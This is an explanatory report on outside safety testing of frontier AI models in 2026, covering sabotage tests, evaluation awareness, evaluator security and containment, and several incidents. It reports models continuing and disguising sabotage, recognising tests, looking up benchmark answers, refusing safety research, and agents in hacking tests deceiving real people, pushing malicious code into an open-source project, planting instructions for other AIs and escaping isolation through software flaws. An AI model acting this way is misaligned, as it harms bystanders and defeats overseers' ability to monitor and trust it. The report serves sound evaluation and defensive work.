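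Evaluators can prevent some cheating by writing clearer rules. CAISI discovered that it had never told models taking Cybench not to look up answers. On another benchmark, it had banned looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. CAISI now lets models study the source code but forbids looking up a ready-made attack. The clearer rules also made its reviewers more accurate. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

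Cutting off the internet removes the easiest shortcut but can make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. In its hacking tests, models can install software and visit a list of approved sites, because real hackers consult documentation. It also suggests extra scoring checks that the model can't see. If models still break the rules, CAISI recommends discarding those runs if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. METR's experience shows that marking them as failures makes the scoring consistent but can understate ability.

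A team that can't publish its transcripts can still publish how it reviewed them. CAISI had been running a popular coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it noticed the difference only from their public transcripts.

After four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during hacking tests, Anthropic ran a simple scan for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

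### Would a model sabotage safety research?

To test a model's tendencies, the team puts it in a situation where it could do something harmful and observes what it does. Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, this kind of test has no flag for the model to find. In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported tests of four Claude models. AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research, and a model that deliberately did this work badly could make later models less safe without anyone noticing.

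AISI had developed the method on earlier models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second language model simulates everything around the tested model, writing the user's messages and making up the results of its tool use. The tested model's instructions describe it as a research assistant inside an AI company.

The researchers build each scenario from four choices: the aim of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the method (such as writing training data), whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model works alone or with a user. Changing one choice at a time shows which ones affect the model's behaviour.

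The April tests used 297 scenarios, and the models worked through each task alone. AISI found no case in which a model started to sabotage the research unprompted. The automated graders flagged some cases, but the staff who read them attributed the flags to grading errors.

In AISI's second test, another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt and the tested model had to take over. It could correct the problem or carry on. AISI also checked whether models that carried on gave users an innocent account of work that their own reasoning described as sabotage.

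| Model | Continued the sabotage | Disguised it, among cases where the earlier reasoning mentioned sabotage and the model carried on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

The second test is less direct evidence about real use, because a model will rarely inherit a half-finished act of sabotage. It could happen when one model takes over from another on a shared project. AISI doesn't know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it, or why Mythos Preview disguised it so much more often. The Opus 4.7 result suggests that a very capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

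The first test's finding of no sabotage is better evidence than the similar finding by Souly and colleagues in the earlier round. In that round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research, objecting, for example, to making models less autonomous. Open refusal is not sabotage, but it prevents researchers from seeing how the model would have done the work. By April, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

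If the 297 scenarios were a random sample of real safety research, finding no sabotage would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At 1%, a company that gave its models 10,000 such tasks could still have 100 sabotaged. But the scenarios aren't a random sample. A more serious doubt is that all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. Running more scenarios would not remove that doubt.

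### How models recognise a test

Souly and colleagues measure evaluation awareness in two ways. They count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it might be in a test, and they show it records of tests and of real work and ask it to tell the two apart.

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 17.1% for the early version of Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence of what the model had recognised. Mentioning a test also didn't necessarily mean that a model believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and then went on as if the situation were real.

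A model can recognise a test from its surroundings, such as tool results that look fake, or from the task itself. Souly and colleagues built software that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran ordinary coding tasks through it. When they paired records of these runs with real ones from AISI staff, the best model picked out the test only 62% of the time, not much better than guessing. Models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios as tests, and often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

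Better imitation therefore reduces suspicion caused by the test's surroundings, but not suspicion caused by the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may matter less than it seems to, because if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour there. This argument is good as long as the model has no other clue that it is being tested. The comparison with AISI's real records was also harsher than necessary, because those records came from everyday coding rather than safety research. A fairer comparison would use real safety-research sessions from inside an AI company, which the company would have to supply.

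It is difficult to remove every clue that a model is being tested. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

A model's awareness of being tested has already greatly limited what one outside assessment could show. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. Ivanov guesses that Apollo could not do the same because it lacked white-box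 access.

### What good behaviour is worth

A model that behaves well in a test might behave well in general, or only when it detects signs of a test. The more likely the second kind of model would be to recognise the test, the less reassuring a clean result is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research in real use. If such a model couldn't recognise the tests, the tests would detect it 90% of the time, and a clean result would lower the officials' estimate to about 1%. But if it had an 80% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout, it would pass 82% of the time, and a clean result would lower their estimate only to about 8%.

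A clean result is still good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave carelessly, or regardless of whether anyone is watching. It is also some evidence about how the model behaves in real situations that look like tests to it, since a model that is always unsure whether it is being tested has a reason to behave well in both. It is much weaker evidence about a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Souly and colleagues admit that their method might miss such a model. OpenAI added a similar caveat to the GPT-6 Astra system card a few days after the model's release, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

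Bad behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret too. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it was actually online. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In AISI's own July 2026 tests, AI agents acted against real people on the open internet. AISI was similarly uncertain how far the model had recognised that these people were real, according to a passage from its technical report that Willison quotes.

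GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents. METR found this somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

That argument is sensible, but it means that neither many faults nor few would clearly be good news. To tell whether a model has fewer faults or just hides them better, evaluators need other evidence of how much their methods miss. METR said traditional testing before release can't provide this evidence, which requires deep access to a company's internal systems. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training would reward the model for hiding its intentions there. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research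 group IAPS, similarly urges governments to make sure models' reasoning stays readable, outside evaluators get better access, and safeguards after release are stronger.

Another way to find out what an audit misses is to test it on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the others. Three out of three is consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%. The researchers also had not trained the models to hide their sabotage, so the test was easier than the case that worries METR. A joint team could ask a developer to include a model trained to hide its sabotage among those it sends for testing, without saying which one it is.

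## Keeping the tests secure and contained

Joint teams hold unreleased models, copies with their safeguards removed, and detailed knowledge of what makes an attack or a weapon work, all of which criminals and hostile states would like to have. The teams also have very capable models try to break into computers, which is dangerous if a model reaches a real computer outside the test. So a team has to protect its models and knowledge from intruders and stop the models it tests from escaping, and evaluators had trouble with both in 2026.

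### Keeping intruders out

METR (2026) published an unusually open account of two attacks on its systems. METR sorts its data into four classes. The two least sensitive cover published results and anything involving only public models. The third includes outputs from private models and the keys to models without safeguards. The fourth covers companies' secrets, such as training methods and release dates. METR keeps the last two classes behind internal barriers, and most of its researchers don't need access to them.

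In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer. A bug in an AI-written app silently disabled the login page, and an attacker got in and stole METR's key to a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing. METR was slow to notice because the developer had provided the computing for free, so METR received no bill, and because heavy use and strange error messages are normal in evaluation work.

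In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents to speed up the work. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a route to a database of unpublished data, including some third-class data that should not have been there. An independent researcher found the fault and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it.

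As far as METR knows, neither attack reached sensitive information. But METR already had a security certification and an outside security consultant, so less experienced evaluators may well be easier targets. Contractors are another weak point. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised users reached the restricted Mythos model in April through a third-party contractor.

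### RUSI's study of outside access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sorts the security risks of outside testing into seven categories. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

| Risk | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model, or trains an imitation on its answers |
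| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login or key |
| Access persistence | A tester's access stays active after the work ends, and someone exploits it |

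METR's March attack was a credential compromise, and its May fault was an accidental exposure. In the study's more serious example of accidental exposure, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network. A controlled interface makes that kind of leak less likely.

Hurel and colleagues also found that risk doesn't depend only on whether access is black-box or white-box. Someone who can only ask a model questions may still be able to train an imitation of it, and a stolen login makes every other risk worse. They therefore recommend matching the protections to the kind of access. Testers should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an intruder will eventually get in. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual measures and assign them to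 the developer, the evaluator or both. They also call for common terms for access levels, shared security standards, and regular revision as the threats change.

Hurel and colleagues warn against blanket restrictions on access in response to these risks. When nobody has mapped the risks properly, developers err on the side of caution and withhold information that evaluators need to run a useful test.

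That advice seems right, although the evidence behind the detailed severity ratings is thin. The ratings are indicative, some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real examples come from fields other than model testing. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The study considers evaluation companies and independent researchers rather than government regulators, so it applies only indirectly to joint teams. It also focuses on what people might do and mostly leaves out models that misbehave on their own, which became the more urgent problem two months after the study came out in May 2026.

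### The incident at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI hacking test took action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted two cyber ranges in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

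The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single effort lasting 34 hours. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and, because of coincidental matches, settled on two software developers who had nothing to do with it. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and hid instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One left accounts and notes that agents in later runs found and used.

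The attack on the project failed because a bystander warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports. The bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, told Reuters that replies from two accounts, both of which the agent controlled, had made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code in isolation. The maintainer then rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

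Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Comparing runs is fairer than comparing their totals of 17 actions and two, because most of those actions were steps in the same attempt. The gap in runs would rarely arise by chance if the runs were independent and the conditions equal. But CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use credentials that another agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also hasn't shown that the two models faced matching conditions. The other five models had 44 runs between them without a detected violation.

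### The decisions that made it possible

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. None escaped or tried to escape AISI's sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separates a test from other systems. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already restricted network access closely in all its other evaluations, so the weakest restrictions were on its hacking tests, where an uncontained agent could do the most damage.

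AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. This decision was harder to avoid than its others, because the filters would have stopped the models from attempting the exercise, but it meant that AISI had to supply another barrier.

In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The danger of a faulty task should have been familiar, because an accidentally impossible task had produced the most extreme case in AISI's 21 July report on cheating.

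AISI also did not tell the agents to avoid deception or using the internet against people. It explained that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

Finally, nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, after an agent sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun as early as 25 July. If the agent had not used Tor, the behaviour might have continued for longer.

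Closing the connection would have prevented all 19 actions, whatever the models' tendencies. Better instructions and a solvable task would probably have made the actions less likely, and live monitoring could have cut them short.

### What AISI changed and what it found

In August, AISI promised finer control over network access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has an intended solution. It also searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which is stricter than its August plan to make staff justify each connection.

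The Zero Energy tests in November ran offline, so the router fault did no harm outside the range. But the fault shows that even careful evaluators make configuration mistakes and need a second barrier in case the first fails.

On 23 October AISI published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Its researchers gave the model a summary of the attack so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried on. In its written reasoning, it tended to conclude, wrongly, that the target was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the model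 continue.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These replays are better evidence of a difference between models than the original figures of 17 and two, because they all began from the same situation. They don't give a general rate of misbehaviour, however, because they cover only one point in one transcript.

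AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently and that the two were working out the scope, but METR's *Updates* page listed no such review in late November. An institute that tests other people's systems should be especially keen to have outsiders examine its own failure. It would help if AISI at least published the agreed scope and a date.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

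The fault was not particular to government testers. Developers and a private testing company had comparable incidents that became public the same summer.

| Who ran the test | Intended internet access | How the models got online | Known effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Open | AISI allowed it | Attempts failed; AISI found no harm |
| OpenAI | None direct | They exploited an unknown software flaw | They got into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
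| Irregular, testing Claude models | None | Someone left a connection open by mistake | They broke into real organisations' systems |
| Irregular, testing an OpenAI model | None | The same kind of mistake | The model exploited a real website |

OpenAI (2026) explained that its hacking test gave the models no direct internet access, but they found and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get online. Fortune (2026) reported that they then went to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A flaw in the software used to isolate a test can therefore let models escape it.

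OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had attacked real organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached a database of real customer or business records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

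Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. Even the full search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. METR says an initial scan of its own tests found no agents hacking outsiders, but for these reasons that is only modestly reassuring.

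Irregular's other incident, with an OpenAI model, happened on 29 July, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had told Irregular about the earlier cases two days before. The cause was much the same. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. A shared name had also misled Claude in one of the earlier incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that its environments had unintentionally allowed internet access.

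Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. In September it withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. The change matters for monitor design because a monitor that relied on the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested it. The reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

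METR has an eight-week agreement, which the two can extend, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It doesn't cover AISI's.

### Realism and containment

AISI opened the internet connection because real attackers can look up a software flaw, download a tool or write to an employee. A model tested without these options may seem less dangerous than it is.

Success in an offline test is more reliable evidence of a model's abilities than failure. If a model breaks into a hardened network without internet access, as both Astra models did, the team doesn't need to measure how much better it would have done online. But the lack of a connection could be the reason a model fails. A team could therefore test offline first and consider a controlled connection only for models that narrowly fail.

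The team has several options between an open internet connection and none. It can install tools the model is likely to need in advance, allow a short list of approved sites, as CAISI does, or supply a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI now uses a stored copy when training its most advanced models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. It made the change after a model got online through a misconfigured server on 20 September and the company had to suspend its main training work for almost two weeks. A model can read documentation in a stored copy but can't deceive a real person through it, so a test of deception would need simulated people.

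Offline tests still need other barriers. In OpenAI's stress tests, some models escaped their isolated environments by combining several software bugs, and others passed messages between machines that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every such attempt, but it expects that stronger models may find weaknesses the company doesn't know about.

Security controls also reduce the independence of outside testing. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them under conditions described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards against hacking must commit to the conditions, and Anthropic takes part in deciding whether a test can safely use the internet. OpenAI also plans to assess testers' requests for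 access. The conditions are sensible, and Anthropic says it follows them itself, but they give developers influence over a choice that can change a test's result. If a developer refuses a connection, the team should say so in its report. A long pause in testing would be the outcome that RUSI's study warned about.

### A checklist before testing begins

A reviewer could have found most of the failures in 2026 in advance by asking for evidence instead of assurances. The questions below draw on AISI's lessons, Anthropic's conditions, METR's experience and RUSI's principles.

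| Question | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Does the test need the internet? | A written reason why installed tools or a stored copy wouldn't be enough |
| Is the environment really sealed? | A failed attempt to connect from every machine, made just before the test |
| Could this model break out? | A record of the model trying to, offline and under close supervision |
| Can the model solve the task within the rules? | A complete solution that uses the same instructions and network |
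| Do any invented names match real ones? | A search of company names, web domains and public software projects |
| Do the instructions set limits? | A list of permitted targets, actions and networks |
| Can runs affect one another? | Separate accounts, and proof that nothing carries over |
| Who can stop a run? | A live monitor that has caught a planted violation, and a named person on duty at all hours |
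| Who holds the keys? | A list of holders, with expiry dates, spending alerts and storage outside the test environment |
| Is the risk decision up to date? | A review that takes account of the newest model's abilities |
| What happens if something gets out? | Contacts at the developer and affected services, and someone with authority to declare an incident |

Anthropic asks testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the model is told it has no access and that is false, it may treat real computers as part of a simulation. "You should not access the internet" is still a clear instruction even if someone has left a connection open. But given how Mythos 5 responded to warnings in AISI's replays, a reviewer shouldn't accept good instructions as a substitute for a closed connection.

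If the seal or the live monitor fails its check, the team should stop any test in which a model can run code. The team can still use question sets in the meantime, since a model that only writes answers can't attack anything by itself. The team can finish much of the checklist before the model arrives, but the supervised escape attempt has to wait until then. A day spent on that attempt would use a fifth of a five-day test window, so a developer that requires it ought to lengthen the window.

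## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Readers of a test report usually can't repeat the tests, because they have neither the model nor the tasks. They can judge the findings only if the team reports exactly which version of the model it tested, what access and how many days it had, how it got the model to perform, what the results were and how uncertain they are, and what it didn't test.

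Leaving out any of these can mislead a reader. A failed attack is fairly reassuring if the team had a month, a version without safeguards and 50 million tokens per attempt, but it means very little if the team had four days with the public product.

### Two reports compared

AISI's December 2026 report on the Zero Energy range and CAISI's July 2026 report on Kimi K3, which the two institutes prepared together, both do fairly well by this standard. The table shows what readers can learn about each test.

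| | AISI on Zero Energy | CAISI on Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards | Kimi K3 as first released |
| Access | No internet, no passwords, extra network access by mistake | A hosted copy, which ruled out some tests |
| Time | GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took place on 10–13 November | At most a week after release |
| Elicitation | A Linux computer and a goal, with the cost of each run | Safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks |
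| Results | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs | 1 of 10 on the range, with a wide margin of error on overall ability |
| Not tested | Outer defences and live defenders | Several kinds of hacking that other models faced |

AISI's report is especially useful because it disclosed the router error, which a reader could never have discovered from the scores.

The information about length of access is weaker. AISI's run dates show that it had GPT-6.2 Astra for at least four days, but not whether it had the model for longer or how it used any extra time. The length of access matters less for K3, which was already public.

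### What a negative result is worth

Evaluators rarely report how likely their test was to find a dangerous ability if the model had one. Without that figure, nobody can say how much a test that found nothing should reassure a minister.

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test never gives a false alarm, but it detects the ability in only 60% of the models that have it. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the test would miss 120 of them. The 700 models without the ability would also pass, so about 15% of the 820 models that passed would have it.

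If the test finds the ability 90% of the time, it misses only 30 models, so 730 pass and about 4% of those are dangerous. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test that a model is dangerous and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, 60% detection | After a clean result, 90% detection |
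| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |

Two officials can therefore read the same clean report and reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe to release. Whether 4% is low enough also depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for the ability to write convincing spam but far too high for the ability to help someone start a pandemic. Ministers make that choice, but they need the evaluators' estimate to do so.

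The detection rate is the hardest number to get. The audit caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, but that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower a 30% chance that a model is a saboteur only to 21%.

A second test can help a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests each detect the ability 60% of the time and neither finds it, the chance that the model has it falls from 30% to about 6%. But if both use the same poor agent software, the second may miss the same 120 models and leave the chance at 15%. A team with a few days left would usually do better to try a different method than to repeat the first one.

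False alarms hardly affect the chance that a model is harmful after a clean result. If the 60% test also flagged 5% of harmless models, that chance would still be about 15%. False alarms matter more when the test flags a model, because about one in six flagged models would be harmless.

### Who sees the findings

Developers and officials see much more of the findings than the public does. A team can usually publish its conclusion and the number of attempts it is based on without revealing dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak or the test questions.

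Commercial secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. Knowing how much computing power a company uses in training can help its competitors, but it can also help an evaluator judge how quickly risks are growing. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

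Anthropic later became more open in those talks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't share all the relevant information publicly, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third level adds access much like an employee's.

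Six METR staff have the third level of access. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. This improves on METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information.

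The other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the first level, so it needs approval to publish on one of the most serious risks the company faces. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

### If the developer releases the model anyway

A joint team that thinks a release is unwise has to persuade someone else to act. It can warn the company's leadership, brief ministers, help likely targets prepare, or publish. Publishing early matters most for an open model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The two institutes published their K3 results four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making the model available to download.

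Publishing can also cost a team its access. METR has acknowledged that criticising companies' redactions could affect what they show it in future.

Governments have other powers, though evaluators don't control them. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The government can act quickly, but export controls are poorly suited to dealing with a bad test result. They usually restrict which foreigners get a technology, and a model that is dangerous abroad is probably dangerous at home too.

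*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Hatheway was writing about the plans that preceded Executive Order 14409, but her objection applies to all voluntary testing. She is right that a team without powers can't deal with a company that refuses to listen, but companies often do listen when a team brings them a fault they can fix.

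### What outside findings have changed

Most of the documented changes are repairs to safeguards, such as OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's restructured filters. In a case involving internal controls, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

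Outsiders have had less success changing how companies describe their risks. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey that Anthropic cited had a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. When METR reviewed the August report, it found that the public version understated how much research was speeding up.

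Cases in which an outside finding delayed or cancelled a release are much harder to find. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted Mythos in the spring because of its hacking ability, and that in August it had no plan to release a stronger internal model called Model 2. Both seem to have been the company's own decisions. Private warnings may have delayed other releases, but outsiders can't credit testing for delays they don't know about.

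### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the most informative outside assessments of that year, though it didn't involve testing a model. It examines how much Anthropic's use of AI has sped up its development of better AI. If the speedup is large, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, leaving evaluators less time to prepare tests and companies less time to build safeguards.

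The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing, headcounts, spending on AI agents, how much code people were writing, forecasts for a future model, and internal surveys. They also did about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

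The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same scores, other ways of analysing them | – | 1.1–2.9 |
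| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of which models to include. The 1.4 figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's team was not unanimous on the overall figure of two, which relied partly on evidence the public can't see.

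METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by helping human researchers. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. METR's uncertainty is much larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2.

Staff believed the effect on their own work was far bigger. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, models wouldn't necessarily improve 12 times as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

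METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic redacted

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of how fast training methods were improving, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe the missing evidence in general terms, and say which conclusions depended on it.

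Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

This is a better argument than commercial secrecy, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

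Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The check would have been useful, since a company can describe safety as a priority while devoting very little of its computing to it.

Mowshowitz recommends that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A joint team also seems well suited to read it, since it already handles companies' secrets. The team could then say publicly, without revealing the redacted evidence, whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

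### What tests of a model can't reveal

A joint team that had tested every model Anthropic released would still have missed most of this. Tests can measure how well a model writes code or designs an experiment, but how much the model speeds up a company's research also depends on how many copies the company runs, what they work on, and how quickly people can use the results.

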